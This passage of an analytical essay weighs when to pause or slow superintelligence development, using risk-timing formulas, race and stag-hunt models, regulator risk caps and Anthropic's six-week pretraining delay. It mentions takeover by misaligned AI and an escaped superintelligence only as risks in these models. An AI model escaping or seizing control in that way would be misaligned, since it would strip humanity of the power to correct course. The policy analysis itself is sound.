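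People who are unsure of the best date should therefore choose a somewhat later one if the risk is high and research is reducing it quickly. Waiting lowers the chance that everyone dies at once, but more of the people now alive will certainly die in the meantime, and that loss cannot be recovered.

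## Can a long delay bring permanent loss to humanity as a whole?

Bostrom's 2003 essay implies that millions of years of delay would be a small loss to anyone who counts all possible future lives, but only if the delay ends and humanity survives it. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity first, or a ban on superintelligence might become permanent. In either case, caution would have destroyed humanity's ability to correct its course, a loss that the asymmetry claim treats as a danger of haste.

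### Danger that lasts and danger that comes once

In Bostrom's surgery comparison, the disease is a state risk and the operation is a step risk. Thousands of nuclear warheads are also a state risk, because each year brings another small chance of war. The launch of a superintelligence is mainly a step risk. Delay gives researchers time to make that step safer, but it also prolongs every state risk that a safe superintelligence could have ended.

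AI development involves both kinds of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, as a step, and continuing to use existing models as a state. A pause temporarily stops the training of stronger models, but existing models can still act against their developers' intentions.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, considers the same trade-off. Delay gives people more time to solve alignment, but it leaves them exposed for longer to dangers such as synthetic biology, which a superintelligence might reduce. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined. This is a useful first test, but it leaves out how fast the risk from AI is falling. If AI is very dangerous and research isn't making it any safer, waiting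 prolongs exposure to the other risks without reducing the risk from AI.

### When is another year worth waiting?

Let *p* be the chance that launching superintelligence today ends in existential catastrophe, and *h* the yearly chance of such a catastrophe from everything else. Assume that a safe superintelligence removes all the other risks. Launching now then secures humanity's future with probability 1 − *p*. If people wait a year, they must first survive that year and then launch at a new, lower risk *p*′, so their chance is (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*′). Waiting is better if

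(1 − *h*)(1 − *p*′) > 1 − *p*.

When *h* is small, this is very nearly the same as

*p* − *p*′ > *h*(1 − *p*).

Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than *h*(1 − *p*). The factor 1 − *p* is there because the other dangers deprive humanity of its future only if the launch would have succeeded.

If the other risks add up to 0.1 percent a year and the risk from AI is 20 percent, another year of delay must lower the AI risk by at least 0.08 percentage points to offset them. If the other risks are 1 percent a year, the AI risk must fall by at least 0.8 points. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* credits a simple version of this model to Binder (2021).

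The rule also gives a best launch date. If the risk from AI falls at a steady proportional rate *r*, people should wait until the risk falls to *h*/(*h* + *r*). The table assumes that the risk starts at 20 percent. The last column repeats the waits from Bostrom's model, which counts only people who already exist.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait if other risks are 0.1% a year | Best wait if they are 1% a year | Best wait for people now alive |
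|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 years | None | None |
| 10% | 29 years | 7.9 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 7.1 years | 3.8 years | 2.6 years |

If the world is otherwise fairly safe, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should therefore accept a much longer wait than someone who counts only existing people. In a more dangerous world, the difference between the two waits is smaller, but it can still be several years.

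In the same model, waiting too long does more harm to humanity as a whole when other risks are higher. In the middle row, where other risks are 0.1 percent a year, launching today gives humanity an 80 percent chance of a long future, and launching after 29 years, the best wait, gives it 96 percent. Waiting twice that long still gives 94 percent, and the chance falls back to 80 percent only after about 223 years. If other risks are 1 percent a year, launching at the best date raises the chance only to 84 percent, and a pause of about 20 years is already as bad as launching today.

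The assumption that safe AI would remove all other risks favours an early launch. If safe AI would only halve them, a year's delay prolongs only the half that it would have removed, and the required fall in the first example is 0.04 points instead of 0.08. On the other hand, *h* may rise during a pause, for example if existing AI models help more people make biological weapons. It could also fall if those models improve vaccines and the detection of new diseases.

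### Carlsmith's estimate

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, made a rough estimate of when delay is worthwhile in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. He assumes that causes other than AI carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of existential catastrophe, or about 10 percent over a century, and that about 0.75 percent of people die each year. Even if safe superintelligence ended both dangers, he calculates, delay would be worth continuing as long as each year of it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points, for someone who counts only humanity's survival, or 1 percentage point, for someone who counts only the lives of existing people.

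Carlsmith thinks safety research could quite easily achieve this, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years". He infers that a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for several years while researchers learned how to make it safe. He is most confident about the early part of a pause, when the easiest safety problems are still unsolved.

Neither number in this comparison was measured. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. A fall of 0.1 points is also far too small for any existing test to detect, so regulators could not check each year whether the pause was still worthwhile.

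The figure for other risks is uncertain too. Researchers have used the long record of natural disasters and the survival of other mammals to estimate that natural causes threaten humanity with extinction less than once in 870,000 years. Almost all of the 0.1 percent must therefore come from human activity, for which there is no comparable record. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives only a 25 percent probability that specialists' forecasts of biological catastrophe are right about the scale of the danger.

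Still, Carlsmith's conclusion would hold despite large errors in his estimate if AI is as dangerous as many advocates of a pause believe. Suppose the risk from AI is 20 percent and a year of research would remove a twentieth of it, or one percentage point. The year would be worthwhile even if the other risks were ten times his estimate.

#### How safe is safe enough?

Carlsmith also criticises some fellow advocates of restraint, who sometimes write as though a pause would be justified even if the risk from AI were 1 percent or less, no matter how slowly that risk was falling. Some would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. He warns that such absolute standards can be a mistake, because humanity remains exposed to other dangers during the pause.

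Under the break-even rule, waiting becomes harder to justify as AI risk falls. If other risks to humanity are 0.1 percent a year and AI risk is 20 percent, research needs to remove only 1/250 of the AI risk each year to justify waiting. Once AI risk is down to 1 percent, research must remove about a tenth of what is left. When it falls below 0.1 percent, another year isn't worth waiting even if that year would make AI perfectly safe, because the other risks during that year are greater than the AI risk it would remove.

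This is an argument against banning any launch until the risk is practically zero, but not against strict standards today, since few people who take the danger seriously think the risk is already that low. Carlsmith himself thinks that if an AI company's failure might kill everyone, the law should require it to prove safety at least as thoroughly as a nuclear plant or an airline must.

### Can faster progress make humanity safer?

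The rule so far holds the other risks constant. But new technology creates some of those risks and removes others, so a general slowdown could leave humanity in danger for longer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress can lower the total risk even if it raises the annual risk at first.

In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Progress leads through a dangerous stretch, perhaps with widespread bioengineering but poor defences against it, to a safer stage. The faster people move, the less time they spend at each dangerous level. If the dangerous stretch takes 100 years and carries a 0.2 percent risk each year, the total chance of catastrophe is about 18 percent. If it takes 50 years at the same yearly risk, the chance is about 10 percent.

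Stopping halfway is the worst choice in this model, because the yearly risk at that point then continues forever. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years but less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000. Going back doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. If this happened enough times, one of the repetitions would probably end in catastrophe.

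It's also possible that no safe stage exists. In that case catastrophe is certain eventually, and speed doesn't affect the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason for hope. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and survival becomes more valuable to them, so they will sacrifice more for safety. Risk may then rise and later fall, as pollution has in some countries as they developed. But in their model, if the value of extra consumption declines too slowly with wealth, governments never spend enough on safety and a catastrophe eventually occurs.

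Their numerical example gives humanity about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival from today. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise this by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same numbers, a ten-year standstill would lower it by about 0.6 points. That is a real loss, but ten years of safety research would outweigh it if the research lowered the risk from AI by just one or two points.

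#### Where the argument fails

The result applies to progress in all technologies together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that it can fail if dangerous technologies speed up and safety measures don't. In one of their examples, the tools and policies that protect people improve on a fixed schedule while risky technology accelerates, and humanity's chance of long-term survival falls from a positive number to zero. People may also do better by supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes it easier to engineer diseases.

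A pause in AI development is a selective slowdown of this kind. Vaccines, ventilation and sewage monitoring for new diseases could continue to improve during the pause. But AI speeds up research in many of these fields, so a pause would slow some safety measures as well as the danger. The argument is therefore stronger against a broad halt than against a ban on only the most capable general systems.

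The argument that delay adds risk is also much weaker when the danger comes from developing new technologies. If each technology carries the same risk no matter when people develop it, moving faster only brings the risk forward, and people can avoid it only by stopping before the dangerous step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider steps that become more dangerous when people take them quickly. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed without changing policy then multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ − 1), because each year is 2^ζ times as dangerous but the same progress takes half as many years. The total risk halves if ζ is 0, stays the same if ζ is 1, and doubles if ζ is 2.

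Supporters of a pause believe AI belongs in the last group. When companies release stronger models every few months, researchers have less time to study each one before the next arrives, so each step is riskier than it would be at a slower pace. If these supporters are right, the simple model's conclusion about speed is reversed for AI, though not necessarily for technology in general.

Poor policy can also reverse the result. The more favourable versions of the model assume that a government balances consumption against safety correctly, given how much it cares about the future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention research arguing that actual policy is far from that balance. They think a slowdown lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting, but one could argue that current AI policy is such a failure.

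The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner alone. According to a *Summary* of his paper, that draft assumed that consumption causes existential risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. If so, growing richer gives no strong reason to expect those risks to decline. The later version makes the danger depend directly on technology and says it withstands the objection.

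*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* concludes that people deciding whether to speed up science in general can usually ignore catastrophic biological risk, but should still support projects that reduce it. It puts about a 6 percent probability on a world in which biological danger is as great as the specialists think, and faster science can still bring that danger closer but cannot also bring safety sooner.

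In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and possibly high. Faster progress makes people richer and safer until growth reaches that rate. Beyond it, slowing down would lower the risk, so the result is compatible with slowing a field that is moving exceptionally fast.

### How a pause might never end

Hardly anyone who wants a pause intends to give up superintelligence forever. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to want humanity to build it eventually. But a pause can last longer than its supporters intended. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes how a pause presented as brief might become a "de facto permaban", or be extended repeatedly without anyone deciding to make it permanent.

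People can keep postponing AI without opposing it. They often weigh an immediate danger much more heavily than a distant one, like a swimmer who resolves to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. They may sincerely plan to launch in ten years and, when the date comes, decide to wait a little longer. Repeated delay can also happen when nobody is inconsistent. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, so that waiting another twenty years suits them. Twenty years later, a new group of healthy, middle-aged people has replaced them and prefers to wait another twenty.

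A pause that expires unless governments renew it is easier to end when people no longer want it, but each expiry date also gives governments another chance to extend the delay. Tying the launch to agreed safety tests would leave less room for repeated extensions, although somebody could still raise the standard each time a system met it.

A pause might also last because superintelligence becomes taboo. Bostrom thinks a moratorium that officials adopt for technical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one that follows a mass political movement against AI. Such a movement might discredit the idea of superintelligence, so that a politician who proposed lifting the ban would be attacked before anyone considered the evidence.

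People may also have good personal reasons to block a technology that benefits society overall. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household that can veto AI development by permanently giving up part of its income. AI is more likely to help the household than to hurt it, but it could displace the household and reduce its income, a loss the household can't insure against. If the household dislikes risk enough, it uses the veto even when development is good for society as a whole. A ban supported for this reason might outlast the fear of extinction, because proof that AI was safe would not protect anyone's income. Governments could weaken this motive by guaranteeing people a share of the gains.

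The third danger is a global system of enforcement. A mistaken ban eventually breaks down if some country or company outside it can still develop AI, but an effective worldwide ban leaves nowhere for development to continue. Bostrom also fears that the agency enforcing such a ban might become a totalitarian world government.

A very long ban would probably need such an agency. Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain a ban for decades without one, because many groups might be able to build dangerous AI, political leaders change, and it is hard to verify that nobody is improving algorithms. Computing power also gets cheaper, and if its price halves every two or three years, a ban that made hardware ten times as expensive would lose that effect within about a decade. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. A ban is therefore likely to end unless governments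 build increasingly intrusive institutions, which could do permanent harm even if the ban was justified at first.

### Barnett's forecast

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. He thought governments might ban development outright, keep extending a temporary ban, or regulate development so strictly that it was legal only in theory.

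He had precedents for each route. Many countries have banned human cloning outright. Germany suspended its oldest reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but never restarted them and closed its last reactors in 2023. Companies in the United States may still build nuclear plants, yet nuclear capacity there has hardly grown since 1990.

More than three years later, no government has adopted restrictions like those Barnett described. The US order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have announced pauses lasting only weeks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, from November 2026, still treats general limits on the pace of development as proposals. Carlsmith likewise says that requiring independent approval of each company's safety case would demand vastly more than current law does.

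These events don't refute the forecast, because Barnett gave no date by which the restrictions had to begin. He also expected demands for regulation to grow as AI improved, and they have. Amodei, for example, has called for legal speed limits. But the waits Amodei proposes last two or three months, so there is little sign so far that a short pause naturally grows into a long one.

### When would abandonment be an existential catastrophe?

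An existential catastrophe can be the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so a pause could qualify without killing anyone. This would be true only if the pause never ended and most of what humanity could achieve depended on the forbidden technology.

The second condition may not hold, because people without superintelligence might still cure most diseases, end poverty and eventually settle other planets, only more slowly. Carlsmith discusses Anthony Aguirre's proposal to give up AI systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build more limited tools instead. If such tools could provide most of the benefits, a permanent ban on superintelligence would be a loss but not an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith suspects that people would have to give up more than the proposal's supporters hope.

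Risks other than AI make a permanent ban on superintelligence more serious. If those risks never fall to nearly zero, one of them will eventually destroy a civilization that has permanently given up the means of reducing them. A ban could then end in extinction even if life under it was excellent. This assumes that superintelligence is the only way to achieve lasting safety, which nobody has shown.

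The first condition depends on whether people can still change their minds. Suppose that each year they have a constant chance *u* of lifting a mistaken ban, and that some other catastrophe has a constant chance *h* of happening. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is *h*/(*h* + *u*). If *h* is 0.1 percent and *u* is 2 percent, which means the ban would last 50 years on average without a catastrophe, that chance is about 5 percent. If *u* is only 0.1 percent, it is 50 percent.

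| Other risks each year | Average length at which a ban is as dangerous as launching now at a 20% risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 250 years |
| 1% | 25 years |

These figures assume that AI is perfectly safe once people lift the ban. They show that even a temporary pause can be as bad for humanity as a fairly reckless launch, but in a calm world it would have to last for centuries.

If the ban might last forever, that chance has to count against the pause from the beginning. Leaving aside other risks, suppose a pause would cut the risk from AI from 20 percent to 5 percent. If permanent abandonment is as bad as extinction, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 16 percent. If a future without superintelligence would be half as good as one with it, the limit is about 33 percent. If every restriction Barnett had in mind lasted forever, which he did not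 claim, the lower end of his range would fall below both limits and the upper end would exceed both.

Abandonment still differs from extinction in a way that matters for premise 3, because the people living under a ban could repeal it at any time, however unlikely that looks. They would lose that power only if a regime made repeal impossible, they lost the knowledge or resources to build AI, or another catastrophe struck first. Excessive caution can therefore destroy people's ability to correct the mistake, but usually slowly and through some further failure, while a superintelligence that escaped control might destroy it at once.

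Because of that difference, governments can design pauses that people can end. Carlsmith argues that a system of restraint should include procedures for approving safe systems and for stopping dangerous ones, and should apply them again at each new level of capability. A ban that simply lasts until a consensus forms has no such procedure. Bostrom thinks a pause by a single leading developer is the least likely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. It may also end too soon, since he estimates that any developer's current lead is only a few months.

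## What if waiting hands the choice to a rival?

In the two-period example, the government that waits also makes the later decision. A company or country developing AI can't be sure it will get to do the same. If it stops while a rival continues, the rival may launch first, and then whatever the cautious developer learned by waiting is useful only if the rival acts on it.

Suppose a rival might launch during a fully informative wait without checking whether the technology is safe. If the rival's version is as likely to be dangerous as the government's own, its launch is worth 40 to humanity, the same as if the government had gone ahead, so waiting does humanity no harm. If the rival is careless and its version has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, its launch is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20. Waiting is then better than going ahead only if the chance that the rival launches first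 is below about 41 percent.

These numbers may understate the cautious government's loss, because the rival now has the technology and the power that comes with it. The government's delay may be a mistake it can never correct. But if both sides stop, neither overtakes the other, and both can start again once they know more. The claim that people can correct excessive caution is therefore much more likely to hold for all developers together than for any one of them.

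Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a single developer can hold back. A developer that is ahead can "burn" its lead by slowing down to work on safety, but only for as long as the lead lasts. A developer without enough of a lead can drop out of the race, perhaps because it refuses to risk destroying humanity even if somebody else will. It can still publish safety research that others use, but dropping out leaves the remaining developers as dangerous as before.

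### Why both sides might prefer to wait

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Carlsmith thinks this description may make the problem look harder than it is. In his example, a country puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent if it alone rushes to build superintelligence, 60 percent if its competitor gets there first, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

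Carlsmith gives only these probabilities, so the values here are invented. Suppose country A values extinction at 0 and a surviving world at 100 if A leads it, 40 if the rival leads it, and 70 if they share power. If both rush, each wins half the time. The table shows what each combination is worth to A.

| | The rival waits | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
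| **A rushes** | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 33 |

If the rival rushes, A should rush too, since 33 is more than 16. If the rival waits, A should also wait, because leading the world is not worth an extra 40 percent chance of extinction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Once both sides are waiting, neither gains by rushing, even if no treaty punishes it. Neither gains by switching alone when both are rushing either, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these values, A should wait if it thinks the rival is more than about 57 percent likely to wait.

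Expectations can therefore fulfil themselves. A government that announces that its rivals will obviously race gives them a reason to do so.

Suppose A values a world led by its rival at less than about 11 instead of 40, and shared power at the midpoint between that value and 100. Then A should rush even if the rival waits, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The game becomes easier if two hurried projects together would raise the chance of extinction above about 77 percent, because A should then wait whatever the rival does.

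Carlsmith's main caveat is that some players may not believe in the danger. A government that puts the risk of extinction at zero will rush regardless. It also has no reason to sign an agreement, since by these numbers it expects 70 whether both sides race or both wait.

### How a race can run to disaster

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask what makes such coordination hard.

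In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each one stops, and a firm that stops can't restart. Each firm's profits grow with its own technology and shrink as its rival's improves. The risk of a disaster comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, so it ends when both firms have stopped. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

A firm deciding whether to keep developing AI weighs the rate at which its profits would grow against the chance of disaster over the same period. Early on, the growth rate is higher than the chance of disaster, so the firm continues whatever its rival does. Later, the chance of disaster is higher, and the firm would like to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

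If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they race no further than the point where the danger matches the growth in profits. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and want to stop too. That point is still later than the best stopping point for the two firms together, because neither firm considers the profits its own progress takes from the other.

A rival may take time to learn that a firm has stopped, however. Until it does, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the danger. If the delay is long enough, two rational firms may race until disaster strikes. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, racing brings disaster at a rate of one per year, if we take their unit of time to be a year. Racing can then continue until disaster only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, so slow news is not much of an obstacle to stopping in that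 example.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that the other might be one that never stops, like Carlsmith's government that doesn't believe in the danger. By the paper's formulas, with an average delay of two years, the firms always race to disaster if each thinks the other is less than about 9 percent likely to be reasonable. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may either stop together or race forever. Above 17 percent, the chance that two reasonable firms race forever keeps falling, and it is at most about 4 percent if each gives the other even odds of being reasonable.

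These limits are low because the illustration assumes an extreme danger. If the disaster rate is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the firms always race unless each thinks the other is at least about 38 percent likely to be reasonable.

Better monitoring can even make cooperation harder. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is reasonable. If each firm needs more than about two years to learn whether the other has stopped, they may still stop together. If it takes one year, neither will stop, because each would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Cooperation becomes possible again only when it takes about seven months or less.

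Defenders of delay usually say that a pause can be reversed, but Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can't restart. They are still working on the case where firms can. They expect that the threat to resume could persuade firms to stop earlier, when stopping would be best for both. But the argument that the race must end at a certain point no longer works in that case, and similar threats could keep the race going beyond that point.

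They also consider state risk, which is danger that continues after both firms stop. A severe but constant state risk doesn't slow the race at all. Raising the danger by the same amount at every level of technology makes firms race for longer, because firms that expect a disaster anyway have little left to protect.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, replaces the rival with a deadline. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. A developer divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control.

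A regulator wants to make two promises. The first is to cap the monthly risk, in the example at about 5 percent for three leading companies combined. The second is to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months, because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely.

Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Without any safety research, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At Gan's central value for productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the computing power goes to safety, so the work would take about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months until the deadline, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the central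 value, the regulator can't keep both promises under any rule.

Under Gan's main policy, the developer spends all its computing power on safety research for 12 months and doesn't improve its models. Its total computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original development path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research.

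Under this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 8 percent figure assumes that safety research is only 69 percent as productive as the central value, the lowest level at which the policy meets both guarantees. At the central value, the chance is 2 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and receive nothing until month 30. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the central value, another version of the policy would reduce customers' loss to about 4 percent over five years, but the chance of catastrophe at that value would be 8 percent.

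#### Why a late pause can backfire

Three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, so a pause that starts too late adds more danger from existing models than it prevents later. A further month of pause raises the total risk from about month 15 if the developer gives all the computing power to customers, or from about month 17 if it moves the computing power from capability research to safety instead.

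This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and pause at the end, but he assumes that research goes fastest once the dangerous system exists. Gan tests a similar assumption. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applies, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to about month 9. Waiting until then instead of pausing immediately lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30 percent to 27 percent.

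#### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year a rival needs to catch up are judgements by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The forecasters also guessed that strict safety assessments would reduce the 75 percent to about 40 percent, and Gan chose the central value for research productivity to match that guess. Other people put the danger much lower. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent.

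The comparison between 75 and 8 percent therefore depends on one set of beliefs. Whether both promises can be kept depends less on the overall level of danger. If the danger at full speed is lower and the regulator lowers the cap in proportion, the required productivity stays the same.

### When the rival keeps racing

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) puts the rival back into the model. The rival starts six months behind the leader and at first makes about four fifths of its progress by copying the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

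| What the two countries do | Chance of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |
| The leader obeys a monthly cap on danger while the rival races | 97% |

For the first year, pausing alone is almost as good as pausing together. An agreement mainly helps by letting the pause last longer. A leader that pauses alone for the full 12 months has no lead left when it resumes, so if it discovers a new problem, it can't pause again without falling behind.

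The monthly cap does badly because it slows the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most dangerous. The rival then catches up, and two highly dangerous projects run at the same time. With no rival in the model, the same cap reduces the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent. A rule that reduces the risk from a single developer can therefore increase the total risk when there is a rival.

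The figures in the table assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can stop the other country's project from doing harm. If the second project continues and stays dangerous, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent with a 12-month pause by the leader, and still 79 percent with a joint pause of 24 months. In that case, the benefit of waiting depends heavily on making the rival's research safer too.

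#### How long could a joint pause last?

A joint pause becomes harder to enforce as time passes. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret project could catch up faster the later it began. In Gan's example, the rival would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. The other side therefore has less time to notice and respond, and needs more monitoring to discourage cheating.

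Eventually the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. With the values Gan chose, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the countries are more evenly matched, there is usually less time to respond.

Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would cheat if it could get away with it. If Carlsmith's stag hunt is closer to the truth, neither side wants to cheat as long as it trusts the other to wait, so monitoring mainly has to reassure each side that the other is waiting. Either way, the ease of correcting a joint pause has a drawback, because a country that can quickly restart its research when the pause proves unnecessary can also restart it quickly in secret.

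Competition matters within a country too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper, compares the risk when rival companies race with the risk when they follow a common rule. In its baseline case, removing the contest between the companies eliminates more than 90 percent of the difference in risk. The companies also slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings immediately, because none can get ahead by keeping a discovery secret. But publication would help foreign rivals, who in Gan's other model already make most of their progress by copying.

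### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has tried a small delay. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to other projects, including alignment. Its existing products stayed available.

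Amodei said the time would go mainly to improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the essay that calls six weeks "very substantial" in this race. According to the passage, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

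Amodei rejects a full pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing the last of these. He thinks the risks depend on how carefully people build AI and can be very small if they make the right choices. He also argues that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, since they compete for the same employees and customers. He admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

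The AI Futures Project measured the delay differently. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. By the same modelling, the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model in further research would have a larger effect if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four.

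Both descriptions may be right. A six-week delay takes up much of a lead of a few months in bringing products to market, but it does little to change when AI becomes dangerous. If Lifland is right, Anthropic also loses little of its research lead, so the delay is easy to correct but gains little time.

Better security could matter more than the weeks themselves. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the rival picks up the leader's methods gives the leader about three more months before the rival catches up. If the leader uses those months to extend its pause, the modeled chance of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent. Stolen weights would help a rival even more directly than copied methods, so protecting them is one of the few ways a developer acting alone can gain time.

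A company acting alone can't do much more than this. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow itself but not the others, so one that pauses could lose its place without making the world safer. Investors also expect speed. The paper cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

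Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly told Fortune (2026) that earlier slowdowns that year were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. Anthropic had said in June that a pause would work only if the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think Anthropic's statement was a genuine call to slow down.

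### What does each side think nobody could correct?

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he concludes an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. He thinks America should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless. It should then go as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

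Lifland thinks the uncorrectable mistake is building a superintelligence before anyone knows with high confidence how to make it safe, and that it hardly matters who builds it. Amodei is more worried that an authoritarian state will build it first. He expects careful developers to find and fix alignment problems as they go. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts that good practice and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence. He also thinks the company's attempt to lead on safety encourages others to race.

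Lifland and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Lifland's fallback plan shows that he doesn't want China to win either, and Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepts that there are other ways to hold China back and that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. They disagree mostly about how much of that lead to risk on an agreement.

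Both fears would satisfy premise 3 if they came true. A country that expects its rival to build a dictatorship that nobody could remove can't use the asymmetry argument to justify pausing alone, because its own caution might also lead to an irreversible loss. It has to compare how likely and how bad the two outcomes are. The argument is much stronger for a joint pause, which gives neither side the chance to pull ahead.

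Studying AI for longer won't show whether China would join a pause. Lifland's plan would test this directly, and in Gan's main example America could run the test without losing its lead. If America stopped for three months and China refused to follow, America would still have about nine months before China overtook it. But that depends on China getting most of its progress from American methods. If China had as much computing power as America and relied entirely on its own research, it would close a six-month gap in about 4.4 months, and a failed three-month trial would use up most of that time.
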